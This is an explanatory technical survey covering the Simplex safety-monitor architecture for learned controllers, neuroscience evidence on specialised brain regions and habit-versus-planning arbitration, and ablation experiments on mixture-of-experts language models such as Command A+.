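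The design has a capable controller with no safety proof, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a monitor that switches between them.

1. Before the machine runs, engineers work out its *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring it to safety without breaking any limit on the way.
2. In each cycle, sensors measure the state and the capable controller proposes an action.
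3. The monitor predicts where that action would take the machine by the next cycle. If the predicted state is inside the region, the action goes ahead.
4. If the predicted state is outside, the simple controller acts instead, while the machine is still inside the region.
5. The simple controller stays in charge until the state is well inside the region, and the capable controller then resumes.

A car approaching a parked lorry shows why the monitor has to look ahead. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. Handing over to a perfect emergency braking system at 39 metres would not prevent a crash. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must trigger braking when the lorry is 42 metres away, or further if the capable controller could accelerate the car before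 the next check.

The proof starts with the machine inside the region. Every action either passes the check, and so leaves the machine inside, or comes from the simple controller, which by definition can keep it there. The machine therefore never leaves, however badly the capable controller behaves. This guarantee differs from that of a dwell time because the machine stays within its limits but need not settle, and it may alternate between the two controllers for as long as it runs. The proof also doesn't show that the machine will finish its job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda that still builds on Simplex, stresses that the two controllers need not offer equivalent functions. In a car, for example, the simple controller may only be able to brake.

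The safety argument depends on several assumptions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Sha co-wrote, states three of them formally. Any action the monitor passes must be safe. The machine must start in a region where the simple controller always has a safe action that keeps the machine there. The safety software must also be operating under the conditions for which engineers verified it. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the action chosen at each moment is safe. For the result to cover a whole run, "safe" must include leaving the machine in a recoverable state, since an action can be harmless now and still make the next emergency impossible to handle. The argument also assumes that decisions arrive in time, because a correct decision is useless if it comes after the machine has left the region. Finally, it assumes that the hardware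 works, since no monitor can stop a car whose brakes have failed.

### Two uses with learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, implemented the design on two real machines. The first was a rotating arm with a pendulum that has to be kept upright. A small neural network trained in simulation balanced it, and a standard linear controller was the fallback. The recoverable region of such a machine has no exact formula, so the team fitted an ellipsoid inside it and calculated an index that is 0 at balance and 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and switched back to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, about a third of the way from balance to the surface. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback took over and steadied it, and the monitor then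 returned control to the network.

The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the controllers every 4. Sending the state to the network and getting an answer took up to 3.98 milliseconds, which left almost no margin, so the monitor also checked that the network's output was fresh. The team left out only one part of the proof, the look-ahead. The monitor judged the current state rather than the predicted one, because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate of the true region. The pendulum never jumped out of the true region in their experiments, but without the look-ahead the proof doesn't guarantee its safety. They also tested points on the ellipsoid's surface in simulation, varying the machine's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

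The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove down a corridor about 20 metres long, guided by a network that used distances from a laser scanner. For the rover, the region consisted of three zones around obstacles. The two outer zones limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 metres per second, and the innermost triggered a stop that a person had to clear. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover but never stopped it, and it finished the course. The researchers had kept the side zones small because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They give no rate of needless takeovers for either machine.

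Bansal and colleagues did measure them, in a driving simulator. Their capable controller was a neural network that drove using camera and laser data. The safety layer used a geometric method that is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and this condition also sets a maximum safe speed. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. They ran each setting ten times.

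With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with one. With the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless, the car finished all ten routes without a safety layer. The older safety layer, which ignored lanes, braked to a halt in nine of ten runs, so a layer that prevented every crash in one test made the car nearly unusable in another. A new version, which used the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, stopped in only three runs, when the obstacle appeared to stick out slightly into the car's lane. In the other seven it eased off the accelerator, and the average time for a completed route rose from 10.5 to 15.1 seconds. The obstacle was placed to provoke false alarms, so these figures don't measure how often the safety layer would interrupt an ordinary drive.

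The improvement makes the safety layer depend on part of the system it is supposed to guard. Suppose that the lane and obstacle detectors both fail, that the lane fault alone causes an accident 20% of the time and the missed obstacle alone 80% of the time, and that the lane fault misleads the new safety layer half the time. By the paper's formulas, the chance of an accident is 84% with no safety layer, 20% with the old one and 52% with the new one. The paper's guarantee does not cover such double faults. The paper also proves that the guarantee is lost if the safety layer uses any output that the obstacle detector depends on. It treats lane detection as independent of obstacle detection, but both come from the same end-to-end network. If the two share internal layers, a fault there could hide the obstacle and move the detected lane boundary at the same time. Shared errors weaken checks between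 language models in the same way.

Another way to reduce needless stops is to tell the capable controller what is wrong and let it try again before the fallback acts. In a second simulator, where the driving software could accept such corrections, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an unseen obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when it began to change lanes before it reached the braking zone.

### What carries over to language models

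All these theorems are about dynamical systems, in which a list of numbers describes the state and known equations, or at least known limits, describe how it changes, so they prove nothing about language models. The state of an AI agent halfway through a software task includes the conversation, the edited files and whatever it has done on other computers. Nobody has equations for how a model changes that state, a score that reliably falls as the work improves, or a map of the states from which a simpler model could recover. A commercial service that falls back to a weaker model resembles Simplex only in its general structure, because the weaker model's reliability is usually no better proved than the stronger one's.

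The theory suggests testing an agent that alternates between two models on whole tasks with switching turned on, because models that work well alone can still combine badly. One model might keep undoing the other's changes, for example. Testers could vary how often the system switches, include irregular patterns, and compare a single threshold with separate ones for handing over and handing back. They could also start the fallback from the first model's half-finished work, instead of from a clean start, to find out when a handover comes too late. No fallback can recover the only copy of a file once an agent has deleted it, so such actions have to be checked beforehand. Tests should also count how often the check blocks acceptable work, since a fallback that takes over too readily can lose most of the benefit of the better model.

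## Evidence from brains on specialised regions and how they are selected

Designers who cite the brain to justify modular AI usually assume that separate regions do separate jobs, and that damage to one leaves the rest working. Those who add a selector also assume that the brain has a similar mechanism. Neuroscientists have tested these assumptions using brain scans and studies of patients and animals, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

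### Regions with one main job

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. To find a specialised region, researchers compare the signal when people view one kind of picture with the signal when they view other kinds. *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition* lists regions found this way for faces, places, bodies and written words. A single neuron is usually called selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to one category as to any other, so a selective neuron can still respond to every other category at half strength.

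The best-known specialised region is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined scans of 1,053 people and outlined more than 4,000 face-selective regions by hand (*Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*). In 69% of hemispheres, the area was two separate regions, so its layout varies from person to person.

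A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Studies of people with brain damage can test whether it does. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* used both methods. The language network is the set of regions that respond more to sentences than to made-up words. In healthy people, it was also active when they worked out the meaning of events shown without words. The study also tested two people, S.A. and P.R., in whom damage to blood vessels had destroyed much of this network. Neither could name a single picture aloud, and P.R. could write the names of only 2 out of 60. Both could still understand the events, so the task did not require the network.

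Reasoning seems separable from grammar, but results from other patients make it less clear that it is separable from the meaning of words. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports that about 70% of participants with language disorders completed at least two of the six categories in a card-sorting problem, but nobody with a severe language impairment did. Many patients who had lost grammar but still understood words did well. S.A. and P.R. also had severe problems with grammar but scored well at matching words to pictures.

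The brain's divisions don't always fall where a designer would put them. Language and arithmetic, which an engineer might assign to separate modules, overlap in the brain. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, damage to certain language areas was associated with poor exact number skills, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the severity of each patient's language loss. Estimating quantities depended much less on language.

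### Shared regions and mixed neurons

Some regions serve many tasks. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, which neuroscientists call the multiple-demand network, become active in almost any demanding task. The face area may also be less specialised than its name suggests. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* describes a long dispute over whether the area handles only faces or any objects that a person has become expert at telling apart. The area responds more selectively to cars, birds or chess positions in people who are experts in them.

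A single neuron can also serve several functions. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond to combinations of task variables, which neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. The Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* describes a possible reason. When researchers trained small artificial networks on 20 tasks at once, the units formed clusters with separate functions. When the networks learned the tasks one after another, as people do, units that already had a function gained others, and many ended up with mixed selectivity. Specialisation may therefore depend partly on the order in which a brain learns things.

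Specialisation also depends on the input the brain receives. In people who are blind from an early age, the cortex that would normally handle vision reorganises. *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals* explains this with the original mixture of experts, in which sub-networks compete to learn tasks and a gating network gives more weight to whichever does best. On this account, a region that gets no visual input can still take on other tasks. The brain copes with the missing input because its regions can change function, which takes time and learning. This is a different kind of robustness from the one modular designs are meant to provide.

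### Habit against planning

The most detailed theory of selection in the brain is about choosing actions. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) starts from experiments with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect food from a tray. Then the experimenters make the food less attractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rat still presses the lever. They deliver no food during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing.

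After moderate training, rats press less. After extensive training, they go on pressing for food they no longer want. Daw and colleagues explain the difference with two systems:

- The *planning* system, associated with the prefrontal cortex, works through the likely consequences of each action. Researchers call this *model-based* control. It takes the food's new value into account at once, but long chains of consequences take effort and bring in errors.
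- The *habit* system, associated with part of the striatum, deeper in the brain, stores a single number for the value of each action. Researchers call this *model-free* control. It is quick, but the number stays the same until the rat performs the action again and experiences the result.

Damage to either system leaves the other controlling behaviour. Rats with damage to the habit system respond to the food's new value even after extensive training. Damage to parts of the planning system makes rats ignore the new value even after moderate training.

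The theory's selector uses whichever system is more certain. Each system estimates the probability that action a in situation s will lead to a reward, and also how far that estimate might be off, measured by its variance:

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a)] & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}[Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a)]<\mathrm{Var}[Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)]\\ \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

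The animal then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), so a larger β makes it pick the highest-valued action more consistently. If β is 5, it picks an action worth 0.8 about 20 times as often as one worth 0.2. The variance measures only the animal's ignorance, so a reward that comes half the time adds no uncertainty if the animal knows that the probability is exactly 50%.

In simulations, this rule reproduced the rats' behaviour. Planning gave more certain estimates early on because it makes better use of limited experience. With more training, the habit system became more certain than planning about the lever press, which is two steps from the food. Planning kept control of the last step, entering the tray. It also kept control when there were two actions and two foods, because the rat had less experience of each.

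The theory also shows how a sensible selector can fail. Suppose the habit system values the lever at 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. The planning system takes the spoiled food into account and values the lever at 0.2, with a variance of 0.02. The rule picks the habit system's value because its variance is lower, so the rat keeps pressing. The habit system's certainty comes from past training, and spoiling the food does not reduce it. An AI selector that relies on each model's confidence has the same weakness when conditions change.

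According to Daw and colleagues, the brain has two systems because a complete calculation would take an impossible amount of computation. Habit is an approximation that needs less computation, like the small model in a commercial router. In their theory, the brain selects between the systems to make accurate enough choices with limited computation, and containing faults plays no part.

### Looking for the selector

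Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty tested the idea in people in their 2014 paper, *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*. According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, volunteers in an fMRI scanner moved through a series of rooms on a screen, choosing left or right twice, and collected the coins in the last room. Before each round, they learned which colour of coin was worth money. Changing the colour favoured planning, while making every colour worth money encouraged habit. The researchers also varied how reliably a choice led to a particular room.

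The researchers then compared several mathematical models with the volunteers' choices. In the model that fitted best, a selector estimated each system's reliability from its past prediction errors and gave more control to the more reliable one. Activity in two prefrontal areas matched these estimates. The link between one of those areas and a habit region also changed with the estimates, but they found no such change for planning regions. The selector may therefore work mainly by holding habits back.

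Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, explain that the selector needs such a simple signal because a selector that took a lot of computation would cancel out the computation saved by using habits. *Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents* applies the idea to artificial agents and defines the planning system's error as 1 minus the probability it had assigned to the outcome. If a choice leads to the expected room 90% of the time, a perfectly informed planner has an average error of 0.18 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the odds are even, its average error is 0.5. The planner's knowledge is equally good in both cases, so this signal, unlike the 2005 rule, does not separate chance from ignorance.

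Kim and colleagues tested 24 adults on a similar task with either two or four options at the second step. People planned more as the number of options grew, but relied more on habit when there were many options and the outcomes were also unpredictable. In the researchers' simulations, planning led to better choices than habit under all four conditions. People therefore moved away from the better method when the task was hardest, which may be a reasonable way to save effort but lowers accuracy.

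*Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) provides more direct evidence that these prefrontal areas do the selecting, which scans alone can't establish. Weak electric currents applied over one of the areas shifted people towards planning or towards habit, depending on the type of current and the task, and changed how often they switched between the two. The same general area also seems to select between other ways of learning. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* links it to the choice between learning gradually and learning from a single event, and *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* links it to weighing advice against one's own experience.

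### Doubts about the two systems

Much of the evidence in people comes from a two-stage task. People first choose between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second stage but sometimes leads to the other's. They then make a second choice, which may bring a reward. If the first choice leads to its less usual stage and a reward follows, someone acting on habit repeats that choice because it was rewarded, while someone planning ahead switches to the other option because it leads to that stage more often. Most people show a mixture of the two patterns, which researchers took as evidence of two systems.

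*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that people given more detailed instructions relied mainly on planning and showed little or no sign of simple habit. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, by the same researchers, explains that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look like someone combining planning with habit. If so, part of the apparent switching between methods was one method working from wrong information. Observers who infer an AI system's choice of method from its answers could likewise mistake one method for two.

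More recent evidence supports separate habit signals, but not a clean separation between brain regions. Ding, Cockburn and colleagues (2026) scanned 179 people for *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*. Planning signals were strong only in people who planned, but habit signals were present whether or not habit influenced the person's choices. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) recorded 661 neurons in two macaques for *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*. All four regions they examined carried value estimates from both planning and habit. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a prefrontal region, many neurons tracked planning values and many tracked habit values.

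If the habit system runs all the time, the brain selects which result to act on after at least one method has already produced an answer. An AI router that reads only the request has much less information, so a cascade, which has a first answer to judge, is a closer match. Daw and colleagues suggest that brains do something similar, continuing to plan only while the likely improvement is worth the extra time and energy.

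Other researchers doubt that the two systems compete. *Hierarchical Action Control* treats them as working together and points out that a rat that ignores the food's new value isn't necessarily relying on habit. It may have failed to recall the value or to act on it. The damage experiments therefore show that an ability is missing more clearly than they show what has replaced it.

### When selection fails

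The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well people abandon a rule that has stopped working. As *Neurocomputational Nosology* describes it, the person matches each card to one of four others by colour, number or shape, and learns only whether the match was right. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. Continuing to follow the old rule is called a *perseverative* error.

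In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, some patients with brain damage keep applying the wrong rule despite being told each time that it is wrong, even though their vision and movement may be intact. In 1963, the psychologist Brenda Milner found more of these errors in patients with damage to the upper side of the prefrontal cortex than in patients with damage to several other areas. Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel (2019), in *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, compared the scores of 328 patients with the locations of their injuries and linked these errors to damage in the right prefrontal cortex. However, the test doesn't isolate a part of the brain that selects rules, because damage to the temporal lobe or to structures below the cortex can also lower scores, as can severe language loss.

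A selector can also work properly but receive misleading information. In a Caltech thesis, Ding found that people with strong obsessive-compulsive tendencies relied more on habit in an experiment, and traced this to an unusually strong encoding of errors in the planning system. A selector that chooses based on past errors would then use planning too little, even if planning worked well.

An experiment with monkeys comes closest to comparing a damaged method with a damaged selector. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) had monkeys repeatedly choose between two pictures. In some blocks of 80 choices, a particular picture was rewarded more often regardless of its position, while in others a particular side of the screen was rewarded more often regardless of the picture. The monkeys had to work out which kind of block they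 were in, and the better option changed partway through.

Three monkeys had damage to the ventral striatum, which helps animals learn the value of objects. Four had damage to the amygdala, which the researchers believe helps select between learning about objects and learning about actions. The table shows how much less often each group chose the better option than six undamaged monkeys did.

| Damaged region | Picture matters | Side matters |
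|---|---|---|
| Ventral striatum | 20.9 points | 3.7 points (not significant) |
| Amygdala | 10.5 points | 7.0 points |

Damage to the ventral striatum, one of the learning systems, mainly affected the blocks that needed it. Damage to the amygdala, the suspected selector, affected both kinds of block, but its largest effect was only half as big as that of ventral striatum damage. The two damaged groups didn't differ significantly in the blocks where the side mattered, which weakens the comparison at its most important point. The amygdala also does more than select, since damage to it lowered performance by 17.2 points in a separate task where the picture always mattered, compared with 9.6 points for damage to the ventral striatum.

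### From brain to design

Luthra used small networks to break down a language model's internal activity on 200 prompts into features. Four networks, one for each subject, used more consistent sets of features than a single network for all four subjects, with an average overlap of 71% against 56%. The experiment did not test the claim that one module can fail without destabilising the rest. It assigned every prompt to the correct network by its known label, so no selector could make a mistake.

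Even the gain in consistency may simply come from the separate networks having fewer features. Each had 256 to draw on, while the shared network had 1,024, and a smaller set could produce more overlap by itself. According to the main text, the gain remains when the sizes are equal, but according to the appendix, Luthra did not measure consistency in that comparison.

Studies of patients and animals give the claim better support. S.A. and P.R. understood events after losing most of their language network, and monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum did nearly as well as healthy ones when only the side mattered. In these cases a region stopped contributing, whereas a faulty AI module often keeps sending wrong results to the rest of the system. Brains are less well protected against this second kind of fault. An epileptic seizure can start in one region and spread through healthy ones. In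 the McGurk effect, which Luthra cites as an example of the senses working together, seeing a speaker's lips form one sound changes the sound people hear. The connections that let vision help hearing also let misleading vision corrupt it. Luthra's design includes such connections, through a shared workspace and feedback between modules, so its modules would be exposed to one another's errors.

The evidence from patients and monkeys also suggests that damage to a selector, such as the routing controller in Luthra's design, can impair performance on a task even when the method for that task still works.

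Some features of the brain may also solve problems that machines don't have. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so habits that use little energy are valuable. An AI operator can use extra computing power to run every method on an important task and compare the answers. Long nerve fibres take up space and delay signals, so it helps if neurons that often work together are close together, which may be why some specialised regions are compact. Software modules don't need to be physically close for these reasons, although experts spread across many chips take time to exchange data.

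Evolution could only modify brains that already worked, and each person has to learn new tasks without losing old ones. Engineers, by contrast, can retrain a network on all its tasks together, or replace a module and restore the old version if the new one is worse. They can also keep identical copies of a module, which protects against broken hardware but not against errors the copies share.

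## Removal experiments on specialised parts of neural networks

In an *ablation* experiment, researchers switch off a chosen part of an artificial neural network, measure which abilities suffer, and then switch the part back on. This is the most direct test of the claim that specialised parts keep a fault from spreading. A mixture of experts is a natural place to start because its parts are separate by design.

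### How a mixture of experts handles a token

A language model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through them as a long list of numbers. In an ordinary model, every token goes through the same large sub-network in each layer. A mixture of experts has many sub-networks side by side instead, and each layer has its own router. Within a layer, a token goes through four steps:

1. The router calculates a score for every expert from the token's numbers.
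2. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores and drops the rest.
3. The softmax function turns the kept scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The kept experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

If sᵢ is the score of expert i, Eᵢ(x) is its output for token x, and K is the set of kept experts, the layer's output is

$$y=\sum_{i\in K} w_i\,E_i(x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in K}e^{s_j}}$$

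The table shows one token passing through a layer that has four experts and keeps two. Each expert here returns one number instead of the long list that a real expert returns.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | 4 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | dropped | (−2) |
| D | −1.0 | dropped | (3) |

Since e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, A's weight is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73, and B's is 0.27. The layer returns 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 1 = 3.2. C and D are not run, so their outputs are in brackets. The details vary between models. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that applies softmax before the selection, which would give A and B weights of 0.61 and 0.22.

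Suppose a researcher now removes A by setting its score to minus infinity. The router keeps B and C, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and the output falls from 3.2 to −0.1. If C had learned nearly the same function as A and also returned 4, the output would be 2.1, a much smaller error. Removing an expert therefore measures both what the expert did and how well the next-ranked expert can replace it.

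### Routing collapse and load balancing

Without intervention, training tends to send nearly all the tokens to a few experts. Experts start with random weights, and one happens to do slightly better, so the router learns to send it more tokens. Because experts learn only from the tokens they receive, this expert improves faster than the others and then receives even more. This is called routing collapse, and *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a small group of busy experts and many that are almost idle. The idle experts waste memory, and the busy ones slow down processing because developers usually spread experts over many chips and the whole layer has to wait for the busiest chip.

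The standard remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the error that training tries to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts in equal use, N times the sum of fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If one expert has a share and a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the result is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. If one expert has a share and a probability of 1, the result is 4. Training can't adjust fᵢ directly because each choice is all or nothing. Instead, it lowers Pᵢ for the busy experts, which then reduces their shares.

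*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a newer method that leaves the error unchanged. It adds a correction to each expert's score before the selection, lowering the correction a little whenever the expert is overloaded and raising it whenever the expert is underused. In the four-expert example, corrections of −0.3 for B and +0.3 for C would change their scores to 0.7 and 0.8. The token would then go to C, although B's original score was higher.

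Both methods can work against specialisation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that balancing serves two purposes that can conflict, since a model may need some experts more than others while the hardware needs them equally busy. With two experts and a text that is half prose and half code, sending all the prose to one expert and all the code to the other also balances the load perfectly. If the text is 70% prose, equal shares require sending some of the prose, a fifth of all tokens, to the code expert.

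Balancing the load across experts interferes with specialisation much more when developers enforce the balance within small batches. During training, each chip usually handles only a few sequences of text at a time, often from one subject. If the penalty for imbalance applies to each batch separately, the router has to spread a batch of computer code evenly over all the experts, so no expert can specialise in code. Qiu and colleagues calculated the balance over much larger and more varied batches. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, going from 4 sequences to 512 raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 41.6% to 43.5%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, a similar change raised the score on school mathematics problems from 48.1% to 54.3%, though the score on a Chinese-language test did not improve.

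Larger batches also made the experts specialise. With small batches, the router used much the same experts for code, mathematics and English literature, but with large ones it clearly favoured certain experts for each subject. Qiu and colleagues also balanced over small random samples from the large batches, to test whether the number of tokens or their variety mattered. This gave almost the whole improvement (a score of 43.4% on MMLU), so variety mattered more than number.

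*Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how load balancing can progressively weaken specialisation when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow subject. Balancing sends tokens to unsuitable experts, which then learn similar things. As the experts become more alike, the router distinguishes between them less, and its choices become even more uniform. Guo and colleagues added two terms to the training error, one that pushes the outputs of the chosen experts apart and one that rewards decisive routing. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, while the load stayed as balanced as before.

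*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3 balances the workload of its experts over large batches, that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL do so by correcting routing scores, and that both methods allow experts to specialise by subject. A removal experiment that finds no specialised experts may therefore reflect how the developer balanced that model more than a general property of mixtures of experts.

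### The test on Command A+

Routing records show which parts of a model are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested for this dependence by removing parts of Command A+, an openly available model from the company Cohere. The model has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them for each token. Its routers pick 8 of 128 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before removing anything, so they couldn't choose the grouping with the most favourable results afterwards.

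The researchers first ran labelled texts through the model and recorded the routers' choices. For each of six kinds of text (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they grouped the 16 experts that the routers favoured most into a family. They then removed one family at a time by setting its scores to minus infinity in every layer, and measured in nats how much worse the model became at predicting each kind of text. A rise of 0.69 nats means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, half the probability it gave before.

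A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

- Removing it had to do more harm to its own kind of text than removing 16 random experts. The researchers made about ten random removals and set the bar at the average harm plus two standard deviations.
- The greatest harm to any other kind of text could be at most a third of the harm to its own.

They also applied a stricter version, which had to hold after allowing for sampling error in both measurements. The table gives the results, with harm measured in nats, on texts that were not used to define the families.

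| Family removed | Harm to its own text | Random-removal bar | Greatest harm to another text | Basic rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | pass by 0.002 | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | fail by 0.009 | fail |
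| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | fail | fail |

Only the Arabic family passed both versions of the test. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among) from 8.2 to 49. For five of the six families, removal harmed the family's own text more than removing random experts did, so most of the families matter but are not selective.

Even in the Arabic result, the damage is only partly contained. A rise of 0.43 nats multiplies the perplexity on English by about 1.5, which an English-speaking user might well notice. The comparison also covers languages only with other languages and skills only with other skills, so it doesn't show whether removing the Arabic experts harms performance on mathematics.

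The other verdicts depended on how the researchers measured harm. On a different collection of texts, the Spanish family was clearly selective. When the researchers repeated the test on a version of the model that stores its numbers more precisely, Arabic passed again with almost the same figure (1.81), but Spanish, which had narrowly passed the basic rule before, narrowly failed it.

The effect of removing the mathematics family looked selective when measured by the probability the model gave to correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems, the same removal lowered its score by 16 points on a mathematics test and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of reasoning. Removing the code family did not change the model's programming score, although the model became much worse at predicting the text of programming problems. These accuracy tests used only 25 mathematics problems, 60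 programming problems and 80 general questions, so the 16-point loss in mathematics represents four problems. MMLU-Pro also contains mathematics questions, so part of the loss there may be in mathematical ability rather than general reasoning.

To check that the method could find modules, Salomone and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier research had found separate groups of experts for languages and for tasks, and they found the same division. On a scale where 1 means identical, the groups for different languages overlapped with each other by 0.60 and with the groups for tasks by 0.19. In Command A+ the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40. But the Qwen3 figures measure which experts the routers chose, not the effects of removing them, so they support the first half of the method more than the second. The researchers also didn't try the method on a model known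 to have no modules.

Another possible weakness is how experts are grouped into families. Salomone and colleagues identify experts by number (30 and 86, for example, belong to both the Spanish and the Arabic family) and remove a family in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. If a family means the same 16 numbers in every layer, the test could miss a mathematics module whose experts have different numbers in different layers.

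Some experts are active on almost every kind of text. Salomone and colleagues also removed up to 32 of these, a quarter of the total, and the model's MMLU-Pro score fell gradually by about 11 points. Removing the 16 mathematics experts had lowered the score by the same amount. With 80 questions neither figure is precise, but heavy use is clearly a poor guide to an expert's importance. The likely explanation is that the routers can select other experts that do similar work.

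### The MIT study of 46 tasks

Two months later, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reported an apparently opposite result in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They looked for specialisation among individual neurons in six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, none of them a mixture of experts. Their 46 tasks cover four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language (mainly grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

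Each task consists of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers. One sentence might begin "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and its partner "The key on the table", which requires "is". For each neuron, the researchers calculated

$$\text{importance} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}$$

where z is the neuron's activity and the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2. Its importance is 0.4. Another neuron may respond just as differently to the two words, but if its activity has no effect on the choice of verb, its gradient and its importance are zero.

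The researchers took the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and measured the overlap between each pair of sets, defined as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. For sets of 1,500 neurons, that means about 340 and 90 shared neurons, respectively. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to recovering the four domains.

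The removal test disturbed the neurons important for one task while the model did another. It gave those neurons the activity they would have had for the other version of the problem, rather than silencing them, in effect feeding the model the wrong information through them. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost.

| Neurons taken from | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
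|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

When the researchers disturbed the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly. When they disturbed the physical reasoning neurons, the models reached wrong conclusions in good English. Silencing the neurons gave similar results, as did choosing more or fewer of them.

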